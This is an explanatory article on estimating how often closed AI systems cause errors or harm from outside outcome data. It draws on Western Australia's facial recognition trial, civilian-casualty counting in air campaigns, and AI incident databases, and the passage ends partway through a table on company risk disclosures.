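# Estimating error rates of closed AI systems from outside outcome data

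## What outsiders can observe and what they must estimate

Police forces, armies, insurers and welfare offices use many closed artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning ones that outsiders can neither query nor inspect. To find out how often a closed system goes wrong, outsiders have to use outcome data, which are records of what happened to people or things after the system was used, such as death records, crash reports, complaints and overturned decisions. The operator releases some of these records, and others come from sources it does not control. The methods for turning them into rates come from older fields, including the counting of war dead and arms-control verification.

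The face-scanning system that Western Australia Police tried out in 2026 is a small and fairly well documented case. For five months, until 31 October, cameras on or near marked police vehicles compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist drawn from police databases and alerted officers to possible matches. The force did not name its supplier, though Biometric Update, a trade publication, spotted the logo of the Japanese company NEC in an official video. The state's privacy watchdog had no formal part in the consultation. Outsiders do have a short set of totals from the Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*: 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified, 10 welfare checks and 9 incorrect alerts.

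The police put the error rate at 0.00065% by dividing nine mistakes by the total number of scans. Bill Rowlings, head of Civil Liberties Australia, called that figure "severely gilding the lily", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Rowlings would wait for the trials of the 122 people arrested, and would put the rate at 50% if half of them escape conviction. Dividing the same nine mistakes by the 292 alerts gives 3.1%, almost 5,000 times the police figure.

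Part of this dispute is about what counts as an error. An error is an output that is wrong by a stated standard, whether or not it harms anyone. The nine alerts are errors by the standard that the person on camera should be the person on the list. Conviction is a different standard, and a poor one for judging software, because a court may acquit someone the cameras identified correctly.

The number of harms can differ from the number of errors. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that officers questioned the person in each of the nine false alerts, but that none of the alerts led to an arrest or a complaint. The count of harms is therefore nine if it includes mistaken stops and zero if it includes only wrongful arrests. An estimate based on complaints would have missed all nine errors. A correct output can also lead to harm, for instance when the camera recognises a man whose photograph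 is still on the list after a court has cancelled his warrant.

### Error measures

Suppose a system scans 10,000 people, of whom 50 are on the watchlist. It finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 60 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not on the watchlist | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false discovery rate is the share of the system's positive calls that are wrong, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags, 60 of 9,950, or 0.6%. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that it fails to flag, 10 of 50, or 20%. Dividing all 70 mistakes by all 10,000 cases gives 0.7%. An operator could truthfully publish any of these as "the error rate", so the phrase means little without its denominator.

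The false discovery rate also depends on the crowd. If p is the share of people scanned who really are on the list, f the false positive rate and m the miss rate, then

false discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p].

If only 5 of the 10,000 people are on the list, the same software finds 4 of them and still flags about 60 others, so the false discovery rate rises from 60% to 94%. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, made this point about the Western Australian trial with a more extreme example. If a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% scans 100,000 innocent people and one suspect, about 99% of the alerts will be for innocent people.

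Published police figures show how far the measures can diverge. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were true. These alerts came from more than three million scans, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reported that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in railway stations between February and July 2026 and got a single alert, which was wrong.

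| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per scan | Wrong alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia Police | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | under 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial has the fewest wrong alerts per scan, a measure that is very nearly the false positive rate because almost everybody who walks past is a true negative. It also has the highest share of alerts that were wrong, at 100%. That figure rests on one alert, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 2.5%, so it would be rash to rank the three systems on it.

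None of the three forces can calculate a miss rate from these totals, because a wanted person who walks past unrecognised generates no alert. Western Australia Police said they immediately deleted the images of people not on the list, and this presumably also removed the images of anyone the software failed to recognise. The totals could come from a system that missed nobody or from one that missed most of the wanted people who passed.

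To measure how often a facial recognition system misses people, a tester must already know who they are. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from 2022 in which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, walked repeatedly past police cameras among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory put the volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and ran the footage through the software, which recognised them on 89% of their passes. The overall miss rate was therefore 11%, but it varied by place and day. It was 7% at Piccadilly Circus on one date and 16% in Oxford Street on another.

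The same tests show that a system's false positive rate depends on its settings. The laboratory put the rate at about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 photographs on the watchlist and about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800, since false matches grow roughly in proportion to the list. A force can therefore cut its false alerts about tenfold by cutting its list to a tenth, without changing the software. An outsider who does not know the length of the list, or the similarity score at which the system raises an alert, cannot apply a rate from one deployment to another. A rate that sounds strict can also produce more false alerts than correct ones. The UK's College of Policing suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000. A system at that limit would have produced almost 1,400 false alerts in Western Australia's 1.38 million scans, compared with fewer than 300 correct ones.

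### What each level of access allows

The laboratory could do all this because it could run the software on inputs it chose. Research on AI auditing classifies analysts by their access to a system. The usual reference, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), describes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor designs inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

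Outcome-only analysis involves less access than the lowest rung of this ladder. The analyst does not choose the inputs, often never sees them, and sees only the outputs that left a trace. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access, which they liken to being able to crash-test a car, is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Their reasons also show what the outcome analyst lacks. A query can test a situation that has not yet arisen, while outcome data, like accident statistics, cover only the past. The answer to a query also comes from the AI system alone, whereas an arrest results from a camera, a watchlist that somebody compiled, an alert and an officer's decision, so the analyst has to estimate how much the software contributed.

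One advantage of outcome data over controlled tests is that they cover whatever inputs actually occurred, with real operators in the loop. Casper and colleagues list weaknesses of black-box testing that come from its artificiality. There are too many possible inputs to cover, the results depend on which ones the auditor thought to try, and a developer who knows the test can tune the system to pass it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly observes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

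Later work still divides access into levels and finds that outsiders remain near the lowest. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to the most advanced systems is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines the middle level differently, as access to the deployed system's logs but not to the model. Those logs would be more useful than the weights for estimating a rate of harm, because they record how many times the system ran and what it output each time.

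### From recorded cases to harm per use

Without logs, the analyst starts from a count of known cases and has to correct it. Let H be the true number of harms of some kind, say wrongly refused insurance claims, that occurred while the system was in use. Only some of them come to light. If each has a probability r of appearing in the analyst's data, the expected number of recorded cases is R = r × H, and so H is about R / r. Some of those harms would have happened anyway, because human clerks refuse valid claims too. Multiplying by a, the share that the AI system caused, leaves the harms due to the system. Dividing by E, the number of uses in which such a harm could have occurred, turns the total into a rate:

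harm per use = a × (R / r) / E.

Suppose 30 wrongful refusals are recorded in a year, out of 20,000 decisions. If one in four wrongful refusals comes to light, there were about 120. If the system caused half of those, its error rate is 60 in 20,000, or 0.3%. Simply dividing the 30 recorded cases by 20,000 gives half that rate. Under other assumptions, the same division could just as easily give too high a rate, because correcting for unrecorded cases raises the estimate and correcting for other causes lowers it.

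R, the count of recorded cases, is reliable only if each case is real and appears once. The same crash can easily be recorded twice if two newspapers report it under different place names.

The recording probability r is usually the hardest term to estimate, because it concerns cases that nobody wrote down. In the Western Australian totals, the arrests, sex offenders, welfare checks and incorrect alerts add up to 287, so at least five of the 292 alerts have no listed outcome. The true gap is probably larger, since one person can be counted in two categories. In interim figures that Biometric Update reported, the same four categories added up to 44 for 33 alerts. The unexplained alerts may be repeat alerts on one person, or correct matches that needed no action. If five of them were unrecorded errors, the false discovery rate would be 4.8% rather than 3.1%. A single average for r can also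 mislead, because the recording probability tends to differ between kinds of case. A death, for example, is harder to overlook than a needless stop.

Estimating the error rate for a group requires that group's own exposure, E. The BBC reported that eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, and the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. A 95% confidence interval for eight in ten runs from about 44% to 97%. On that simple test, chance readily explains the imbalance only if black people made up about 44% or more of the faces scanned, and outsiders cannot determine that share from the total of three million faces alone.

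The attributable share, a, is close to 1 when the harm could not have occurred without the system, such as a stop triggered by a false alert. For refused claims, civilian deaths or car crashes, a may be anywhere between 0 and 1, and estimating it requires asking what would have happened without the system.

Because the terms are multiplied and divided, an error in any one of them throws the estimate off by the same factor. For example, halving r doubles the estimate. If a, r and E could each be off by a factor of two in either direction, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 64.

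The equation also shows why a rising count is weak evidence on its own. Suppose for simplicity that the system causes all harms of the relevant kind.

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Share recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| Twice the use | 200,000 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
| Better recording | 100,000 | 10 | 40% | 40 |
| Worse system | 100,000 | 20 | 20% | 40 |

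An analyst who has only the last column cannot tell the three later rows apart. Where a is below 1, harms from other causes may also have gone up. The Western Australian trial shows on a small scale how greater use can raise the number of errors. Incorrect alerts rose from two in the interim figures to nine in the final ones, but total alerts rose from 33 to 292, so the share that were wrong fell from 6.1% to 3.1%. The rise from two to nine is therefore no sign that the system got worse, though two errors are too few to show that it improved.

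Analysts borrow from existing practices to estimate these terms. Open-source investigators use public photographs, videos and documents to establish whether a reported case happened and whether the system was involved, which makes R trustworthy and provides a starting point for estimating a. Incident databases collect such cases and supply R for whole classes of system, though not all their entries are harms. The OECD's *Western Australia Police Deploy Real-Time AI Facial Recognition Cameras* (2026), for example, dates from June, early in the trial, and concerns the risk of misidentification. Casualty estimation helps estimate r, mainly through capture-recapture, which infers the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between incomplete lists.

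Arms-control inspectors check declared totals against a sample of sites or items, and the same approach is relevant to E and any other number that an operator declares about itself. Outsiders have no such check on the police figures. When the Met announced that a pilot in Croydon, south London, had scanned almost half a million people with one false alert, the civil liberties group behind Statewatch's *England* (2026) made a freedom of information request about the project. The force replied that it would include the information in its annual report, due around October.

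## Establishing individual cases from public evidence

In a war, outsiders usually have to build R, the count of recorded cases, one case at a time from videos, social media posts, local news and satellite images, because they seldom get totals like the ones police forces publish about their cameras. The main handbook for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published with the University of California, Berkeley. Airwars, a non-profit group that has tracked civilian harm from military action since 2014, sets out its working rules in its *Methodology*.

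On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a sports hall in Lamerd, in southern Iran, while students were training inside. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop*, a joint brief by Human Rights Activists in Iran, Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, put the reported toll at 21 civilians dead and 110 injured. US Central Command denies that American forces struck the city. Anyone who counts Lamerd as an American error therefore has to show that the strike happened, whom it killed and whose missile it was.

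### From a post to a case file

Investigators begin by searching for public evidence. Under the Berkeley Protocol, they record their question and search terms, ideally in every relevant language, so that others can see how they found the material and what they may have missed. An English search for Lamerd, for instance, would miss residents' posts in Persian. Airwars researchers read local-language news, residents' groups and memorial pages every day. They also use armed groups' propaganda when it is relevant to an incident, and label it as propaganda.

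Investigators have to save what they find quickly, because platforms tend to remove graphic footage, which can be the best evidence. OHCHR's minimum for use in court is the web address, the page's source code and a full-page screenshot. A careful investigator also keeps the video file, the comments and a note of who saved them and when, and computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes with practically any change to the file. If the code still matches years later, nobody has altered the copy since the investigator saved it, though the original footage may have been fake.

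Old footage can also resurface with a new caption, so investigators look for its first appearance. Researchers following the *Yemen Methodology & Collection Protocol* of Bellingcat, an investigative group, log each reverse image search along with the site and time at which the picture first appeared. The earliest copy they find may not be the original, which could have been shared in private messages first. Platforms often remove the time and location that a phone stores in its files, so the picture itself becomes the main evidence of when and where it was taken.

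Investigators locate a strike by matching buildings, roads and hills in the footage with satellite images. Bellingcat's *The al-Khamis Market Strike* located a strike on a Yemeni market this way, using images from before and after the attack. Airwars records an exact location only if it has images of the damage at that spot. If a report merely names a school, Airwars labels the location "nearby landmark", since the bomb may have fallen next door. At Lamerd, a few dozen metres could matter a great deal because the hall stood beside a Revolutionary Guards base. Human Rights Activists in Iran noted that the BBC examined satellite images and found no clear damage to the base.

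Shadows help establish the time of day. If a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, the sun was at an angle of arctan(h/s) above the horizon. On a known date and at a known place, the sun passes through that angle at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which one it was. Satellite images from before and after the strike narrow down the date.

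Identifying the cause is harder. EconoTimes' *Airwars Lists 21 to 23 Civilian Deaths in Disputed Iran Strike* (2026) reported that Airwars had mapped damage in Lamerd from what appeared to be three Precision Strike Missiles, a US Army weapon, which is evidence against the American denial. In many other strikes on Iran, the munition does little to identify who was responsible, because both air forces use many of the same types and neither publishes a systematic account of which targets it hit.

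Public evidence rarely explains why a force chose a target. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against the Islamic State group (ISIS) bombed two houses in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. The coalition posted a video of the strike and called the target a car bomb factory. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal later obtained the military's investigation through a freedom of information request. Nieman Storyboard's *The Uncounted* reports that, according to the investigation, the military may have confused the houses with a disused facility nearby. In Iran, the US military reportedly uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting aid that incorporates the language model Claude. A military spokesperson has said that it may not be possible to trace the use of AI in targeting afterwards. A good case file can thus establish that a strike killed civilians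 but leave the AI system's share of the harm (*a*) unknown.

The next task is to remove duplicates. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), on Gaza, defines an incident as a moment in time and space at which sources allege that an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Researchers merge reports that seem to concern the same incident. If one post mentions nine dead on a street and another twelve, they must decide whether there was one strike or two, and either choice can make the count wrong. Victims' names help, and in Gaza Airwars compares them with the health ministry's lists. It takes the latest figure from each source and publishes the lowest and highest as a range. For Lamerd, the range is 21 to 23 deaths. Airwars does not count people missing under rubble as dead until a source reports that they are. If sources disagree about whether the victims were civilians, the lower figure is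 zero.

Airwars then grades the incident:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A force has accepted responsibility |
| Fair | At least two credible sources, and likely or confirmed action by the force nearby on that date |
| Weak | A single source, often with details of the victims |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible |
| Discounted | Evidence that the dead were fighters, that another party was responsible or that no civilian came to harm |

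A case can receive the top grade, "confirmed", only if someone accepts responsibility. Until someone does so for Lamerd, it cannot be "confirmed", however good the footage. The criteria also vary somewhat between wars. In Gaza, one source naming the attacker is enough for "fair", because local sources usually assume the bombing is Israeli.

### Counts of the Iran war

Different groups report different totals from such cases. Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 1,443 civilians killed from 28 February to 23 March, including 217 children. The group uses public material and a network of contacts inside the country. It includes a case only if two independent sources agree on details such as the time, the place and what happened, and it keeps official Iranian figures separate. For the same period, Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) reported at least 130 incidents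 in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured.

Dividing the first number by the second, which gives 11, does not produce a meaningful figure for deaths per incident, because the 1,443 people did not all die in those 130 incidents. Some of the incidents may have involved only injuries, and the Iranian group's contacts could report deaths that never appeared online. A mean would in any case be a poor summary of a period in which one strike, on a school in Minab, killed at least 168 children.

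Dividing incidents by strikes seems more useful because it resembles harm per use. The US military said it had hit 8,000 targets by 21 March, and 130 incidents would be 1.6% of that. The true share could be far higher, because a single strike can hit several targets and Airwars could list only the incidents that somebody had reported. The 130 also include Israeli strikes, which the 8,000 leave out.

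*Between Missiles and Repression* (2026), from the Iranian group's news agency, HRANA, later extended the count to 8 April. Anadolu Agency's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı* (2026) reported a later total from the Iranian judiciary, and Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) reported another from a different Iranian official.

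| Collector or outlet | Period | What the total counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Activists in Iran | 28 February to 23 March | Civilians killed | at least 1,443 |
| Airwars | 28 February to 23 March | Incidents that reportedly killed or injured civilians | at least 130 |
| HRANA | 28 February to 8 April | All people killed | at least 3,636 |
| Anadolu Agency | From 28 February, announced 22 June | All people killed | 3,519 |
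| Press TV | Two wars, announced 22 November | All people killed | nearly 7,200 |

The 3,636 dead were 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people whose status the group could not confirm. Civilians made up between 47% and 66% of the recorded dead, depending on how many of the 714 were civilians. The judiciary's figure does not count civilians separately. Although it is within 4% of the group's total, each list could include hundreds of people the other missed, and only a comparison of names would show whether this is so.

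The fighting resumed in June. *Iran says 38 killed, more than 400 injured in US strikes* (Naharnet, 2026) gave the health ministry's count for 22 June to 17 July, and *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) reported 18 more deaths in a single night at the start of September. The November total includes deaths from both the June 2025 war and the 2026 war, so the rise from 3,519 to nearly 7,200 does not show that deaths in 2026 doubled.

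Collectors define "incident" differently. HRANA listed 6,324 incidents, almost 50 times as many as Airwars, partly because its list covered a longer period but mainly because it included incidents without casualties. Attacks harmed civilians or damaged civilian property in 77% of the incidents HRANA documented. That percentage would be a fair estimate for all strikes only if HRANA were as likely to hear about a bomb on an isolated missile store as about one on a block of flats.

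### Starting from strikes

Khan and Gopal avoided this problem in *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in November 2017. They started with air strikes, whether or not the strikes had harmed civilians, and went to find out what each had done. By then, the coalition had acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, according to Democracy Now! (2017), which interviewed both reporters. That is about 0.6% of strikes, or one in 157.

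The two reporters chose three places in northern Iraq that ISIS had held. Aden is a densely built district of East Mosul, Qayyarah is a provincial town, and Shura is a small settlement that most civilians had left before the heaviest bombing. Gopal told The Real News that these were broadly representative of the places ISIS controlled, though the reporters did not pick them at random. In each area they tried to cover every strike. They walked street by street, as they explained in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), and used before-and-after satellite images to check that they had not missed a destroyed building. They excluded houses demolished in revenge after ISIS was gone.

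The reporters visited nearly 150 sites, and their sample consisted of 103 strikes. Khan went to all 103. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and checked each reported civilian death with health officials, security forces or local administrators. They found that 20 of the strikes (19%) had killed civilians, some 31 times the official rate. These strikes killed 75 civilians in total, and the coalition had not acknowledged any of the deaths. Khan told PBS News Hour that in about half of the 20 cases there seemed to be no ISIS target nearby.

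The survey produced a rate because it also counted strikes that killed no civilians, which a list of allegations leaves out. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes, 200 of them kill civilians, and 50 of those 200 lead to a public allegation. Ten more allegations are false. An investigator who checks all 60 will find that 83% are true, and would find the same if those 60 allegations had come from 10,000 strikes. The figure measures only the accuracy of the allegations. Khan's later work for the *Times* started from a list of this kind. She told Amanpour and Company that she had visited the sites of 60 of the 340 incidents the coalition had accepted as credible. Such visits can test whether the military described its mistakes correctly, but they cannot show how often its strikes kill civilians.

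Searching every strike site in an area brings r close to 1 there and gives E by direct count, but the sample is small. Khan told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that half of the strikes at the first ten sites she visited had caused civilian casualties. The 95% confidence interval for five in ten is 19% to 81%. For 20 in 103, it is 12% to 28%, and even the lower end is about 19 times the official rate. The real uncertainty is wider because the calculation treats the 103 strikes as independent random draws, when they came from three chosen places.

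The reporters thought their rate was probably too low for the campaign as a whole. The sample left out West Mosul, where the destruction was worse, and all strikes after December 2016, when the US let more commanders call them in. The coalition also had better informants in the north than in other provinces. Many families of ISIS members had fled or were in camps, so their dead children were missing from the sample. The rate may also be too high, because a house-to-house search finds strikes on buildings in towns, whereas the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably include many on vehicles and positions in open country, where fewer civilians would have been at risk.

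Another difficulty is that the coalition's definition of one "strike" covers both a single bomb on a single vehicle and dozens of bombs on a whole compound, so the official denominator may not match a count of sites on the ground. The Iraqi air force may also have carried out some of the 103 strikes. This is a smaller worry, because Khan said that the one-in-five rate held both for the full sample and for the strikes identified as the coalition's. None of these problems looks large enough to explain a 31-fold gap.

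A similar survey could measure how often strikes kill civilians in a war where commanders use an AI targeting aid. It would give the rate for all strikes together, unless the military disclosed which targets the software had suggested.

### False reports, silence and official objections

False allegations raise R. Ten news sites may all be repeating one post, which OHCHR calls circular reporting, so investigators ask for sources that are independent of each other. Airwars also assumes that victims were civilians unless a source indicates otherwise, which will sometimes be wrong. Official lists contain false cases too. The Intercept (2021) found that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility in a report for 50 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, although allied countries had carried out most of the strikes.

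Stricter rules for admitting cases exclude more false cases but also more true ones, so the recording probability r has to be the one for the rule in use. Suppose there were 100 harmful incidents and a strict rule admits 40 of them. An analyst who borrows a recording probability of 60% from a looser list will estimate 40 / 0.6, or about 67 incidents. Using the correct probability of 40% gives 100.

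In Iran the larger problem is underreporting. Internet traffic fell to about 1% of its normal level during the bombing, and by 19 March Human Rights Activists in Iran had documented at least 1,830 arrests on allegations that included sharing material about the war with foreign media. The shutdown and the arrests both make people less likely to post footage, which lowers r just when the strikes are most frequent. Recorded cases can then level off or fall while the true number rises. A shutdown also affects some places more than others. Tehran province accounts for 45% of the incidents on HRANA's list, and an analyst cannot tell how much of that reflects where the bombs fell rather than where witnesses could still send reports.

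*Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* (Qadirli, 2026) reports a similar unevenness in the records of the June 2025 war. The conflict database ACLED lists no deaths from strikes on two days in Tehran's District 5, in areas where about 752,000 people lived. It lists about 62 and 80 deaths from two strikes in District 1, where 456,000 people lived in the affected areas. ACLED calls these population figures "exposure", but they count residents rather than strikes, so they cannot serve as E. The zeros for District 5 may mean that nobody died or that nobody managed to report a death.

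Military officials have often rejected outside counts. In July 2017 the Pentagon disputed the method and conclusion of an independent review that estimated coalition strikes were killing a dozen civilians a day, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon disputes report of 12 civilians a day dying in Trump’s war* (2017). Khan said the coalition's most common reason for rejecting an allegation was that it had no record of a strike in the area. The objection is serious in principle, because witnesses can easily mistake one air force for another. She and Gopal tested it by sending the coalition the coordinates of all 103 sites. Officials replied that several of the strikes were probably not theirs, in some cases because their nearest strike had been 600 metres away. When Khan then found the coalition's own videos of strikes in those places, the officials answered that they could only go by the log.

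A related complaint is that reported locations are too vague, and more precise ones sometimes help. After Airwars supplied coordinates for strikes on Tabaqa, Syria, in March 2017, the coalition found three matching strikes in its records and accepted one death and one injury, though residents had reported far more (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). In another case, Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of a strike in Mosul that had reportedly killed up to 22 civilians, but the coalition still closed the file as "non-credible".

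The military has evidence that outsiders lack, above all the video from its aircraft, but that video is less reliable than it sounds. Airwars (2023) reviewed declassified assessments, including one of a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, that killed a child. During targeting, the crew had seen a person dragging "an unknown heavy object", which reviewers recognized as a smaller person when they played the footage on a 62-inch screen.

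Some objections mainly concern the morality of the war and don't change an estimate of how many strikes killed civilians. The coalition told critics that it took far more care than ISIS did, and Human Rights Watch (2017) replied that ISIS was hardly the standard to meet. Khan's later articles were criticized on the website of Air University, a US Air Force institution, for leaving out why the coalition was fighting.

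The official and outside totals for the campaign against ISIS differ widely. Airwars had recorded at least 8,198 civilian deaths by 2023, of which the coalition had admitted 1,437. For the battle of Raqqa alone, The World's *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10* (2019) compared 162 deaths in a Pentagon report with more than 1,600 that Airwars and Amnesty International had documented. Donatella Rovera of Amnesty said that outside groups were the first to document most of the cases the Pentagon counted. The official list is therefore partly a copy of the outside ones, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is close to complete.

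## What incident databases record and miss

Airwars and HRANA compile their lists for one war at a time. For AI systems in civilian use, the nearest equivalents are public incident databases, which can supply R for many systems and countries. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, published by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend mainly on news reports.

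### How an event becomes an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database usually starts when a reader finds a story and submits it through a web form. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by May 2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit what they happen to read, though some set up alerts or search for cases.

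Human editors then decide whether the story describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An allegation is enough, and the editors do not investigate whether it is true. Near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it counts if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and stops itself. The database puts security flaws that nobody has exploited in a separate category, "issues", and excludes most errors in testing.

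An entry covers one event, however many articles describe it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries containing 4,743 reports, with between 1 and 58 reports each. Editors add a later lawsuit or recall to the original entry as another report. If the same system causes a similar harm in a similar way on another occasion, they can file the new event as a "variant" of the first. They generally treat a pattern without identifiable cases as an "issue" rather than an incident. Police in Western Australia gave a total of nine wrong alerts but few details of the individual stops, so the alerts would probably make one entry at most, and an analyst who counted entries would miss at least eight of them.

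The OECD monitor does this work mostly by machine, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

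In May 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. One reason for the difference is that the monitor scans the news every day, while the AI Incident Database depends on volunteers noticing a story. The monitor also splits single events into several entries, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. A court report that appears months later may well become a new entry. The monitor also includes trend pieces that describe no single case. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed trend pieces and duplicates.

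Duplicates do not explain the whole gap, though. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD entries for actual harm, then merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. The merged set contained 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and 6,129 of these came only from the OECD monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told the language model merging the records to keep them apart when unsure.

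### Which harms get recorded

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise that an AI system caused it, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. The recording probability, r, is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the case has passed the earlier ones. If the chance is 80% at every stage, r is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and if it is 50%, r is 1.6%.

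A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States easily gets into an incident database. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant has the money to pursue a complaint, no journalist reports the problem, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Bias cases that reach court are more likely to be recorded, presumably because a lawsuit gives journalists a named victim and documents to quote.

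Most of the news sources are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that the outlets supplying the most reports to the AI Incident Database were American or British, led by The Guardian. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents the database held in May 2024, so their reading habits alone could affect the totals. The most frequently named operators were famous companies, with 39 incidents for Tesla, 36 for Facebook and 28 for Google. Tesla's lead could reflect heavy use or press attention as much as danger.

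Companies seldom fill the gaps. Richards and colleagues found public responses from developers or operators for only 5.8% of new incidents since the database began tracking responses in 2023. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases also usually lack sensitive material such as an AI agent's written reasoning or browser history. The databases are therefore little help in estimating *a*, the share of the harms that the system caused.

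Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a constant bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years. If r is 5% in both years, twice as many recorded cases means twice as many harms. But press interest is rarely constant. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went. The OECD has also noted that incidents were getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. The falling share could mean that incidents were growing more slowly than the use of AI, or only that journalists were writing more about other AI topics.

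They also argue that a database with some double counting still gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because it misses so many incidents. This is convincing for common, hidden harms such as biased credit decisions, but less so for rare and conspicuous ones. If robotaxis kill five people in a year and every death makes the news, a database that records each death as two incidents will show ten.

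### What companies tell investors

Companies know about incidents that never reach the press, so their disclosures could in principle reveal some of what the databases miss. In the US, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these disclosures cover AI harms.

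The researchers identified the companies that had provided or operated the systems in their 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies. A language model assigned each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings, to one of 24 risk types, such as privacy or lack of robustness. The researchers compared its labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and 100 passages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had already disclosed that type of risk and whether it disclosed the risk or reported the incident itself afterwards.

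| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
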